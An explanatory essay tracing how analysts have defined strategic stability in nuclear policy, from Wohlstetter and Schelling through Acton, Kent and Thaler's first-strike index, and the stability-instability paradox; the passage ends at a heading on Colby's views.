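# Narrow and Broad Definitions of Strategic Stability since the Cold War

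## Where the idea of strategic stability came from

Strategic stability has no agreed definition in nuclear policy. In its oldest sense, it describes two nuclear-armed rivals who have no reason to attack first because neither could destroy the other's ability to strike back. American analysts developed this idea in the 1950s, when the US government feared a surprise Soviet attack on bombers sitting on runways. Later writers and governments broadened the term to cover any first use of nuclear weapons, war between great powers, and even the general state of relations between them. A few would now abandon the term.

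### Bombers on the ground

In 1946 two Americans published books with opposing views of how atomic bombs would be used. Michael Gerson's chapter in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), a collection of ten essays on the term, begins with these books. Bernard Brodie expected the bombs to fall on cities, and thought that surprise would gain an attacker little if the victim could retaliate in kind. William Borden expected an "aerial duel" in which each side attacked the other's atomic forces first and cities later. Borden had seen the danger that an enemy might destroy nuclear forces before they left the ground. Brodie had identified the remedy for this danger, which was an assured ability to retaliate.

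In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, led a study of American bomber bases that showed how vulnerable they were to Soviet attack. In a war, the bombers were to fly to overseas bases, take on fuel and bombs there, and go on to Soviet targets. Many of those bases were within Soviet reach, and the aircraft were parked close together beside the fuel tanks. According to Gerson, Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent abroad. The United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union in 1953, 1,169 to 120, but that lead would not have helped if the weapons were destroyed on the airfield.

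Protecting the force would take years and a great deal of money. In the meantime, the United States relied on pre-emption. It would watch the Soviet Union closely and launch first if it saw signs of an imminent attack. President Eisenhower said of the bomber force that "if it stayed on the ground it might never get off".

Analysts took some time to see a flaw in this answer. If exposed bombers gave Washington a reason to launch early, exposed Soviet bombers gave Moscow the same reason, and each side's readiness to launch early gave the other a reason to launch earlier still. Gerson points out that analysts had very little evidence that Moscow saw it this way. Strategists who thought of Soviet leaders as ideological and expansionist simply assumed that they would reason about vulnerable bombers as Americans did. One public hint that they did came in April 1958, when the Soviet foreign minister,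 Andrei Gromyko, protested against American bomber flights over the Arctic. He asked what would happen if Soviet bombers also took off in response to meteors on a radar screen. The two fleets would meet over the ice, and each side would conclude that the other had begun a war. Gromyko was making propaganda (the US government replied, correctly in Wohlstetter's view, that the bombers had never flown such missions except in planned exercises), but he described the same mechanism that American theorists were writing about that year.

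### The power to strike second

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the belief that two nuclear powers deter each other automatically, like two scorpions in a bottle. He thought this belief confused the ability to do damage by shooting first with the ability to do damage after being attacked. A country may be able to do terrible damage if it shoots first but very little if it shoots second, and only the ability to shoot second deters an attack. This is usually called second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a first strike, which is a nuclear attack intended to destroy a country's nuclear forces before it can use them.

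One journalist had written that even ten thousand Soviet missiles would not make aggression sensible against an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that if the ten bombers were kept at ten separate points in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack of that size.

Surviving an attack was also only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force had to operate in peacetime at an affordable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms. It then had to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. No weapon did well at all six. The Polaris missile submarine, for instance, was very hard to find, but it might also be hard to get an order to it in war.

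In one paragraph near the end of the paper, Wohlstetter turned from American vulnerability to the case where both sides are vulnerable. He compared it to a gunfight in a Western, where each man can kill the other if he draws first. Drawing first is each man's only reasonable hope of surviving, so waiting is reckless even for a man who doesn't want to fight. If both sides have forces that can survive an attack, this reason for haste disappears. Wohlstetter acknowledged that keeping forces alert, dispersed and mobile protects them from a planned attack but somewhat raises the chance of an accidental one.

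### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had recently taken up nuclear questions, made the two-sided case his main subject. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, or that the other thinks he is about to, and so on. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this reasoning could lead two perfectly rational players to war. He reprinted the analysis as a chapter of his best-known book, first published in 1960.

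The model in Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, is small enough to give here. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. If only one attacks, the attacker scores *h* and the victim −*h*; in his example *h* is 0.5. So both prefer peace. Now add a known probability *p* that the other side will attack even though it should not, through madness, miscalculation or somebody's mistake. Leaving aside one's own chance of such a slip,

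- waiting is worth (1 − *p*) − *hp*;
- attacking is worth (1 − *p*)*h*.

Attacking is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both sides wait. With *p* at 0.8 instead, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1. If *p* exceeds 1 − *h* for only one side, the other can predict the attack and attacks too.

Protecting the weapons reduces what a surprise attack can gain. If the gain is almost nothing, say *h* = 0.1, the formula implies that a rational government would strike first only if it thought the other side was more than 90 percent likely to attack.

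Schelling looked for a spiral of mutual suspicion but did not find one between calculating players. Either the basic risk is high enough to make one of them attack or it is not, and suspicion of the other's suspicion adds nothing. The spiral appeared only when he let the players act from nerves, so that each became more likely to shoot as he grew more frightened, and each could see the other's fright. Later writers kept this distinction and gave separate names to the question of whether weapons alone give a calculating leader a reason to strike and the question of how frightened people behave in a crisis.

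In another chapter of the book, Schelling drew the practical lesson that "the stability of the balance" is what matters. The balance is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. On this view, a weapon that can kill only civilians is reassuring because its owner gains nothing by using it first, while an accurate weapon aimed at enemy missiles tempts its owner to strike first. Each side should even hope that the other's submarines stay hidden. American officials came to accept this. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling recalls Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in the 1960s, telling the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable forces. Asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, McNamara replied that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable themselves.

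### A word from physics

In the same foreword Schelling explains where the vocabulary came from. An equilibrium in elementary physics is stable if it recovers from a disturbance and unstable if a disturbance destroys it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, and a marble balanced on an upturned bowl does not. "Balance" was another word for equilibrium, and Wohlstetter's "delicate" another word for unstable. In the nuclear case the push might be a false alarm, an accident or a political crisis, and the question is whether the two sides settle back into not attacking. (The historian Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces Schelling's use of the image to the economic models of his training instead.)

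The image leaves open what is supposed to be stable, and early users answered that in different ways. Schelling writes that his generation usually spoke of the stability of deterrence rather than of strategic stability. According to Gerson, the word "stability" at first stood alone, without "strategic", "crisis", "arms race" or "first strike" in front of it. That was the usual practice, with at least one exception. A secret American paper of October 1958, *Stability a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems*, has a section headed "A Model for Strategic Stability". Two months earlier, a US government working group had defined stability as "freedom from the threat of surprise attack".

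People at first applied the word "stability" to different conditions. In 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Eisenhower to expect a time when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, regardless of who struck first. The panel called this a period of "instability" and advised the government to stay out of it as long as possible, although it is close to what later strategists meant by stability.

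East and West also disagreed early on about scope. In November 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of how to inspect weapons. The Soviets wanted to deal with the sources of tension, and proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The meeting ended after five weeks without agreement.

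### The terms that followed

Three narrower terms grew out of this work. One is first-strike stability, in which the vulnerability of the two sides' forces gives neither a reason to strike first. Colby takes the standard formulation from Glenn Kent and David Thaler, who wrote at the end of the Cold War. In their formulation, both leaders have considered how vulnerable each side's forces are. Neither thinks force posture is putting the other under pressure to strike first in a crisis, and neither sees an advantage in striking first to avoid the worse outcome of being struck. Force posture means the size, type, deployment, alert level and planned use of a state's forces. Analysts could quantify much of this, such as silo hardness or missile accuracy, and during the Cold War they built elaborate models to do so.

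Crisis stability is a wider concept than first-strike stability. It is the absence of pressure to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, including pressure from misperception, stress and poor communication. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) treats first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because a leader with well-protected missiles may still get bad advice or misread a signal. Schelling's frightened householder is an example of a crisis stability problem.

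Arms race stability, the third term, is the absence of incentives to build up or improve nuclear forces. It does not always accompany the other two. Schelling imagined a country that must have 100 missiles left after an attack to deter one, facing an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying their target. If the country owns 200 missiles, the enemy must fire just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it owns 400, the enemy must fire more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. Larger arsenals on both sides would then make a first strike harder, and a race to build them might leave both safer in a crisis. Schelling warned that the example was far too simple to justify an arms race, but it does show that reducing weapons and increasing stability are different aims.

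### The 1990 statement and Warner's three levels

The closest thing to an official definition of strategic stability comes from June 1990. In a joint statement on future arms talks, the United States and Soviet Union (1990) undertook to ensure strategic stability through agreements that would make forces more survivable, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and set "an appropriate relationship" between offensive and defensive weapons. They also meant to put fewer warheads on each missile. The two governments did not formally define the term, but their aims are plainly those of Wohlstetter and Schelling, who were also concerned with the first strike and the forces that could survive one. McDowell, in *Stability by Any Other Name*, measures later Russian and American documents against a narrow definition that he finds close to this statement. He mistakenly calls the statement the first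 use of the term that both governments agreed on. Eleven years earlier, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev had signed the United States and Soviet Union's *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* (1979), in which they promised to strengthen strategic stability by, among other things, reducing the risk of surprise attack. The 1990 statement gave a fuller account of how to achieve it. Legvold, in *Contemplating Strategic Stability in a New Multipolar Nuclear World*, suggests that 1990 may also have been the only time both governments clearly embraced the concept.

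Usage has since spread well beyond that text. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the talks on New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, sorted it into three levels, which Acton reports:

1. Most narrowly, strategic stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first and of incentives to build up a nuclear force.
2. More broadly, it is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states.
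3. Most broadly, it is a regional or global security environment in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

The rest of the argument can be placed on the scale these levels form, though some positions fall between or outside them. Even the first level is broader than the 1990 statement. It covers all first use, which means being the first to use any nuclear weapon in a conflict, for any reason and on any scale. A state that fires one small nuclear weapon because it is losing a conventional war had an incentive for first use, even if its missiles were never in danger. Acton's own definition is narrower and excludes that case.

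The same two countries can also be stable at one level and unstable at another. Two nuclear powers might fight a conventional war in which neither is tempted to use its nuclear weapons, and they would be stable at Warner's first level but unstable at his second. The reverse is true of two powers that stay at peace for decades with their bombers lined up beside the fuel tanks, because each side would have a reason to strike before its own bombers were destroyed.

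## The narrow definition: fear that the other side will strike first

Acton, who helps run the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wanted to define strategic stability once more in terms of the fear that Schelling had described. In his 2013 definition, two states that deter each other have a stable relationship "if neither party has or perceives an incentive to change its force posture" out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He admitted that any definition is partly arbitrary and chose his for clarity, which might help people agree on policy or at least see why they disagreed.

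The words "has or perceives" cover two kinds of mistake. A government may fail to notice a real threat to its missiles, or it may fear a threat that doesn't exist. For example, a government that overrates its enemy's missile defences may put its own missiles on alert unnecessarily, and this is no less dangerous than an alert prompted by a real threat.

"Force posture" includes the decision to fire, and "in a crisis" excludes a surprise attack in peacetime. Acton points out in an endnote to his chapter in Colby and Gerson's volume that such an attack might still count as a failure of first-strike stability, depending on why the attacker launched it. The definition does cover peacetime preparations that a government makes because it fears what an enemy might do in a future crisis.

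### One motive only

Acton counts an incentive for first use or a build-up only if it comes from fear of the other side's first use, whereas Warner's first level includes every such incentive. Acton agrees that governments should also try to remove the reasons a losing state might have for firing a nuclear weapon, but he would not call those reasons strategic instability. In a 2011 book on disarmament, he counted any incentive to enlarge a nuclear force as arms race instability, but by 2013 he had limited the term to build-ups that come from fear of a first strike.

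Acton describes his definition as narrower than Warner's first level, and as far as motives go, it is. In the range of actions it covers, it is slightly wider. Warner's wording mentions using weapons and building them, but a frightened government can also send its bombers to remote airfields or its submarines to sea. Five invented cases show where the two definitions part:

| What a state has an incentive to do | Unstable at Warner's first level? | Unstable under the narrow definition? |
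|---|---|---|
| Launch its missiles because it thinks the enemy is about to launch | Yes | Yes |
| Fire one weapon at invading tanks because it is losing a conventional war | Yes | No |
| Build mobile missiles because the enemy could now destroy its silos | Yes | Yes |
| Build missiles for prestige, or to keep a factory open | Yes | No |
| Put its bombers on alert because it fears a nuclear attack | No | Yes |

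Acton leaves out the other motives mainly because a remedy for one may make another worse, and he thinks a broader definition hides this trade-off. He and Schelling both argue that once two states have quarrelled badly enough for nuclear war to be a real possibility, neither state should feel that it must strike first. They do not claim that fear of attack is the usual cause of war.

Sorting incentives by motive is difficult in practice because motives are harder to observe than weapons. A government that is losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon partly to stop enemy tanks and partly because it expects to lose its launchers next. Even the people who gave the order might not be able to say which reason was decisive. The narrow definition is therefore easier to apply to the pressures that a given set of forces would create than to a war that has already happened.

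### The same fear at different speeds

Most writers who define strategic stability at all define it as crisis stability plus arms race stability. Acton objects that this makes the two look like separate phenomena. He sees one fear, which produces different behaviour depending on how much time a government has to act on it:

- Within seconds, minutes, hours or days, it can use its nuclear weapons.
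- Within hours or days, it can raise the alert level of its forces.
- Over months or years, it can deploy weapons it already owns, or move them, as Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.
- Over several years, it can build more weapons or develop new kinds.

Most nuclear forces are not fully ready to fire on an ordinary day. In a crisis, a government can disperse its bombers, move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, send submarines to sea, and fit warheads to missiles if it normally stores them apart. These steps make the weapons harder to destroy, but they can also look like preparation for an attack, even if the government doesn't mean to alarm its enemy. They also add to the risk of accidents that Wohlstetter noted, especially if leaders who fear losing contact with their forces have given commanders advance authority to fire.

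A slower response can also frighten the other side. If a state builds missiles because it worries that its old ones are vulnerable, its neighbour sees only that it has more missiles. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The neighbour may then build too, and both enter the next crisis with larger forces and worse relations.

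Putting all these responses on one scale means that the same purchase can be a sign of instability and also reduce it. Suppose a country orders missile submarines because it fears that a first strike would destroy its missile silos. Under Acton's definition, the order is a sign of instability, since fear of a first strike has changed the country's force posture. Once the submarines are at sea, however, the country has less to fear, and the relationship is more stable than before.

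The definition also doesn't distinguish degrees of instability. It counts a relationship as unstable whether a government feels pressure to launch within ten minutes or to order a new submarine, though the first is more dangerous. Anyone comparing two situations also has to consider how strong the pressure is and how quickly it would take effect.

A state that expects its missiles to become vulnerable in five years might attack now, while they are safe. Under Acton's wording, this preventive attack would count as instability because the attacker fears what its enemy could do in a later crisis, but a preventive attack meant to halt a rival's economic rise would not.

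### When striking first pays

Some invented numbers show how the fear works. Suppose a leader thinks a nuclear war would do his country 70 units of harm if he struck first and 100 if the enemy did, while peace would do none. Striking first brings 70 units of harm for certain. The expected harm from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance of an enemy attack. He should wait if that chance is 60 percent, since the expected harm is then 60, and strike if it is 80 percent, since the expected harm is then 80. The two options are equal at 70 percent, which is the harm from striking first divided by the harm from being struck first.

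If the enemy moved half its missiles to submarines, the leader's first strike would destroy fewer of them and the retaliation would be heavier, raising his country's loss from striking first to 95. He would then have reason to strike only if he thought an enemy attack more than 95 percent likely. If a first strike could not reduce the retaliation at all, his country would lose 100 whether it struck first or second, and even a leader certain of attack would gain nothing by going first. More accurate missiles have the opposite effect. If they cut the loss from striking first to 40, a leader would have reason to strike whenever he thought an enemy attack more than 40 percent likely.

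Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who worked at RAND, reached the same comparison in the 1980s because he was dissatisfied with the usual way of calculating deterrence, as he explains in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). American analysts asked whether a Soviet first strike would cost Moscow more than the status quo, which they set at zero. The answer was always yes, since the United States could always do terrible damage in return. Kent objected that a Soviet leader in a deep crisis might not believe the status quo was still available. That leader would compare the cost of striking first with the cost of striking second, multiplied by the chance of having to strike second. An American president would do the same. If the gap between the two costs was large on both sides, each would have reason to strike quickly because the other did too.

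Weapons and their protection largely determine how much damage a country would suffer in each case. But the chance of attack in this comparison is one leader's estimate, which can rise within hours even if no missiles move.

### Small strikes and frightened people

Acton thinks Cold War writers applied Schelling's idea too narrowly in two ways. First, they concentrated on the large first strike, in which a state that believes nuclear war is about to begin tries to destroy as much of the enemy's arsenal as it can. He thinks a frightened state would be much more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down. In 2013 only Russia came close to being able to make a large damage-limiting strike against the United States, but any nuclear power could fire one weapon.

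This correction changes what survivable forces can achieve. When the leader above thinks an attack is 60 percent likely, he does not launch a full first strike, because his expected loss is 70 if he strikes and 60 if he waits. Suppose he can also fire a single weapon at a remote military base. He thinks the enemy is equally likely to back down, leaving him with a loss of 10, or to reply with everything, leaving him with a loss of 100. His expected loss from the single shot is therefore 55, which is less than from waiting. If the enemy puts its missiles on submarines, a full strike becomes pointless, with an expected loss of 95, but the expected loss from the single shot is still 55. Protecting the leader's own weapons would probably help more, because the enemy would have less to gain by attacking them. If he saw this and lowered his estimate of an attack to 30 percent, his expected loss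 from waiting would fall to 30.

The second correction is that pressure, bad advice or poor communication may also push a leader to strike. Cold War analysts concentrated on the hardware they could measure. Some technical remedies even make human judgement more important. In a 2017 talk to physicists, Joshua Pollack of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gave the example of a state that prepares to launch its missiles as soon as it has warning of an attack on their silos. This can discourage an attack, but a false warning could then start a war.

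The fullest attempt to work out how leaders might reason their way to a first strike came from RAND. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, began by writing short stories that ended in a nuclear attack, drawing on history, fiction, war games and conversations with people who worked on nuclear plans. He checked the reasoning in the stories against psychological research and sorted the results into the paths by which a leader might reach the decision. Most involved desperation and fatalism, with rather little calculation. A leader might conclude that striking first was the only chance of survival, however small, or that the final escalation had begun and he should fire while he still could.

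Davis found three ideas especially dangerous: that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first, and that striking second would be far worse. The first two push a leader's estimate of the chance of attack towards 100 percent. Ordinary habits of thought can do this without new evidence. People tend to ignore small probabilities, exaggerate the merits of the option they are leaning towards, and see an opponent as purely malevolent. Once a leader stops considering the possibility that the enemy will hold back, the leader's estimate exceeds a threshold of 70 percent or even 95 percent.

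Some influences work in the other direction. Davis notes that political leaders are seldom overawed by military calculations, usually ask several people for advice, and care enormously about losing even a small part of their country. They might not behave this way under the stress of a nuclear crisis, and some might already have delegated part of the decision to military commanders. His evidence shows which lines of reasoning are plausible but cannot show how likely they are, because there have been no nuclear first strikes against nuclear powers to compare with the stories.

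Davis also used "first-strike stability" to mean the likelihood that nobody would, for any reason, make a large nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland over some long period, such as the next hundred years. Kent, who reviewed a draft of Davis's report, was using the same term at the same institution for something much narrower.

### Conventional threats to nuclear forces

In the 1950s, the only plausible way for a state to stop a nuclear attack before launch was to launch a nuclear attack of its own. Acton argues that this is no longer true. Accurate conventional missiles might destroy some nuclear forces on the ground, and so might boost-glide weapons, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide to the target at very high speed. Missile defences could then intercept what the victim managed to launch. If a state has 100 missiles, and its enemy can destroy 80 with conventional weapons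 and intercept 15 of the other 20, only five will arrive. The state may fear this outcome even if the enemy's weapons would never work so well, and Acton's definition includes such fears too.

An attacker could disable a state's nuclear forces without hitting the missiles themselves. Acton includes weapons that could destroy a state's ability to operate its nuclear forces, and Pollack describes how a crisis might lead to such an attack. American missile defence depends heavily on sensors in space, so a country that fears for its ability to retaliate has a reason to blind them early. The United States, in turn, has a reason to destroy that country's anti-satellite weapons, which it could do quickly with long-range conventional missiles. But satellites and large radars also provide early warning of nuclear attack. Either side might mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear first strike,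 even if the other side meant only to protect its own satellites or get past air defences.

The definition's wording does not quite cover all this. It refers to concern that an adversary might "use nuclear weapons first", and a purely conventional attack on nuclear forces is not nuclear use. For example, Pollack reported in 2017 that South Korea was planning a system called Kill Chain, which would find North Korean nuclear missiles and destroy them with conventional ones before they could be launched. North Korea has a strong reason to fire early if it fears losing its missiles this way, but South Korea has no nuclear weapons to use first. North Korea's fear of the United States fits the wording better, since the United States could add nuclear weapons to a conventional attack. Acton's reasoning extends to both cases, because he traces instability to the vulnerability of nuclear forces. A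 definition that referred to an attack on those forces with any weapon would follow his argument more closely.

Such a wording would also bring some conventional wars closer to Acton's boundary. A state whose army is being beaten has a motive for nuclear use, but Acton excludes that motive from strategic stability. If the same campaign starts to destroy the state's radars, or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, the state gains a motive that his definition covers.

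### Putting a number on it

Analysts began to calculate stability almost as soon as they began to discuss it. In 1958, the secret American paper *Stability* modelled surprise and retaliatory missile attacks mathematically. The best-known later attempt is Kent and Thaler's *First-Strike Stability*, published by RAND in 1989. Kent took up the subject after President Reagan proposed a national missile defence in 1983 and its supporters said it would make the nuclear balance more stable. He thought nobody should make such a sweeping claim without doing the calculations.

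The calculation, as the RAND memoir explains it, starts with one side attacking the other's nuclear forces. The attacker first strikes the most rewarding targets, submarines in port, because one warhead can destroy many. Next come bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos, and last the patches of ocean or sky where submarines and bombers might be. At each step the attacker uses up some of its weapons and destroys some of the victim's. It stops when a further attack would save too little to justify the weapons used.

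The results are the number of weapons the victim has left for retaliation and the number the attacker has left to use against the victim's cities, industry, leadership and other things of value. Kent and Thaler converted each number into a percentage of value destroyed, with each additional weapon destroying less because the most valuable targets would be hit first. They estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80 percent of what the United States valued but only about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American targets were more concentrated.

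The next step was to give the outcome a cost for each side:

*C* = *D*(own) + *λ* × [1 − *D*(enemy)]

Here *D* is the share of a country's value destroyed. The second term adds a smaller cost for enemy value that survives, on the assumption that a country at war also wants to hurt its enemy. Kent set the weight *λ* at 0.3. If each side loses 70 percent of its value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

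Each side has two such costs, *C*₁ if it strikes first and *C*₂ if it strikes second. The index of first-strike stability multiplies two ratios:

Index = (*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂ for the United States) × (*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂ for the Soviet Union)

If neither side would gain by striking first, both ratios are 1 and the index is 1, the most stable result. If either side could strike first and lose nothing, the index is 0. Each ratio is also the threshold from the earlier example, the chance of attack above which a side expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting.

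Suppose that whichever side strikes first loses 60 percent of its value and destroys 80 percent of the other's. The cost of striking first is then 0.66, and the cost of striking second is 0.92. The ratio of the first cost to the second is about 0.72 for each side, and the index is about 0.51. If better-protected forces raise the first striker's loss to 78 percent, the ratio rises to about 0.97 and the index to 0.94.

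*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) had already applied the method to the superpowers' arsenals of the late 1980s and found no undue instability. According to the memoir, each side had enough survivable weapons, even on an ordinary day, that the other could not greatly limit the damage to itself by striking first. *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991), by Paul Chrzanowski of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached a compatible result for American forces. It estimated that after the cuts then under negotiation, a surprise attack on unalerted forces would still leave about 2,500 reliable warheads able to reach their targets. Chrzanowski warned that this figure might be too high, since it assumed more B-2 bombers than the United States then seemed likely to buy.

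Some other results were less welcome. Kent and colleagues found that reducing the number of weapons does little for stability and may harm it, because the types of weapon and how they are based matter more than the total. If a country scraps submarines and keeps the same proportion of the rest at sea, it has fewer weapons that an attacker cannot find. The memoir adds that some cheating on arms control treaties could be stabilising, a finding the team chose not to emphasise. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles hidden, neither could hope to destroy them all. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide missile defence built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally weaken first-strike stability. A defence small enough to stop only an accidental launch or a third country's missiles might do no harm,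 but the first phase of the American plan seemed larger than that.

Kent's results on alerts appear to contradict Acton. Kent found that sending submarines to sea and readying bombers in a crisis improves stability, because it makes these forces harder to destroy, and he recommended that leaders on both sides learn to see such moves that way. Under Acton's definition, a government that feels it must do this out of fear is already in an unstable relationship. But they are describing different moments, since Acton is concerned with the pressure to raise the alert, and the signals and accidents that may follow, while Kent is concerned with the incentive to strike once the forces have dispersed. They agree on what would be best, because Kent preferred forces that were safe every day without an order from a frightened leader.

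### What the calculations leave out

Kent used his index to compare one set of forces with another, not to measure how stable the world was. He thought that crisis stability as a whole could not be quantified, and hoped only to make sure that the weapons would not help drive a crisis out of control.

The index has weaknesses even when it is used only to compare situations. A pair of sides with thresholds of 72 percent each scores about 0.51. So does a pair in which one side has a threshold of 51 percent and the other has nothing to gain from going first, though the two situations call for different remedies. The index also depends on the weight *λ*. In the example with 60 and 80 percent losses, it is 0.56 if neither side cares about hurting the other and 0.44 if each cares about that as much as about its own survival.

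The cost formula is also a poor guide to small wars. If each side lost 1 percent of its value and then stopped, the cost to each would be about 0.31, nearly all of it from enemy targets left undamaged. Two governments that had just avoided destruction would be unlikely to count those undamaged targets as a serious loss. A model built on this formula is therefore of little use for analyzing the limited strike that Acton thinks most likely.

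Chrzanowski, who made such calculations himself, called the work a cottage industry. He said the models simulated a massive exchange very crudely and could address only a narrow class of questions about stability. Their results depended on assumptions about how many weapons were on alert, whether missiles would leave their silos in time, and how much damage was enough to deter. He thought the main lesson for first-strike stability, the importance of basing forces where they can survive, needed no model. Davis, by contrast, argued that vulnerable weapons do affect decisions but that analysts usually give them too much weight compared with how people think under pressure.

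The number of countries involved has changed too. Kent's index covers only Washington and Moscow. Pollack counts at least five pairs of hostile nuclear powers and notes that a country's measures against one opponent can alarm another. For example, if North Korea fired a missile at the United States, four or five American interceptors would fly towards Russian airspace to meet it. Russian radars would presumably detect them, and Russian officers would have to work out what they were.

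Some critics have rejected strategic stability itself because of faults in the models. Acton names Thomas Scheber and David Yost, and replies that they have confused the concept with particular attempts to calculate it. He compares this to giving up on nuclear deterrence because one dislikes the game theory that a few specialists apply to it. His reply to that argument is convincing, because a leader who expects an attack and has his bombers on an open runway has a reason to launch them, whatever the value of *λ*. Wohlstetter and Schelling had recognized this thirty years before Kent and Thaler published their index.

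The reply does leave the narrow definition without a way to measure stability, so people can use the word loosely. Davis complained in 1989 that people called the weapons they liked stabilising and the ones they disliked destabilising, with no concrete idea of what either term meant. Acton's definition is stricter even without numbers, because anyone who calls a weapon destabilising in his sense has to say which government it would frighten and what that government would then do with its own nuclear forces.

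## Definitions in between: vital interests and great-power war

Acton's definition does not cover a losing state's use of nuclear weapons to stop an invasion. For much of the Cold War, American policy in Europe depended on threatening such use. The United States and its NATO allies believed that the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces, so they threatened to use nuclear weapons first if those forces attacked. Two contributors to Colby and Gerson's volume, Elbridge Colby and Christopher Ford, argued that a definition of strategic stability has to deal with such threats. Colby, then an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, defined stability in a way that allowed states to keep making them. Ford, who later worked on arms control at the State Department, asked whether great powers have any reason to fight each other, with any kind of weapon. Both took up an old worry that making nuclear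 forces safe could make smaller wars more likely.

### The stability–instability paradox

If neither of two nuclear powers can disarm the other, neither has much reason to launch a first strike. Each may then feel freer to start a conventional war, because it doesn't expect the other to answer with nuclear weapons. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart described it in 1956, but most people cite a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* quotes Snyder's claim that the more stable the nuclear balance, the less stable the overall balance at lower levels of violence. Snyder thought both sides would also be less inhibited about the limited use of nuclear weapons.

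Suppose a government expects to gain 20 units from a conventional war but to lose 100 if the war turns nuclear. Its opponent's missiles are exposed, and the opponent might fire them early, so the chance of nuclear war is 30 percent. The expected result of attacking is a loss of 16, so the government does not attack. If the opponent moves its missiles to submarines and the chance falls to 5 percent, the expected result becomes a gain of 14.

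Snyder had Europe in mind. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration had announced a strategy that relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union itself. Once Soviet weapons could devastate the United States, carrying out this threat would have been suicidal, and West Europeans worried that Moscow knew it. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling recalls that some analysts saw a danger of "too much stability", which might protect a Soviet attack on Western Europe from an American nuclear response. He says the issue seemed to disappear after the Cuban crisis of 1962, but Colby cites a 1977 lecture in which Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, raised it again. Even Wohlstetter came to share the worry. According to Kurita, he and Stephen Prowse complained near the end of the Cold War that the usual discussion of stability assumed that countries attack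 mainly because they wrongly expect to be attacked.

The best statistical evidence for the paradox is suggestive but thin. In a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) studied pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992, counting a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Moving from unstable to stable was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. But the sample contained only 46 disputes, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Being able to reach an enemy's homeland is also a much weaker condition than being able to retaliate after a first strike.

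Theory doesn't settle the question either. In Kroenig and Trager's model, rivals avoid conventional war if one of them could disarm the other, because both know that the war would turn nuclear. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that other models give the opposite result. A nuclear advantage may make its owner more aggressive, so that an unstable balance produces more wars. Or, if a conventional war might turn nuclear by chance, the side with the stronger army may hold back, which makes fighting more attractive to the weaker side.

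Kurita, who writes for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, thinks the paradox now mainly helps nuclear powers that have weaker conventional forces and want to change the status quo, because their arsenals discourage a stronger opponent from retaliating with full force. He expects both sides to respond by looking for ways to use limited force, which raises the risk of nuclear use and may eventually damage stability at the nuclear level too. Pakistan and India may be an example. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, but scholars disagree about whether the tests encouraged the fighting.

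### Colby: nuclear weapons for vital interests only

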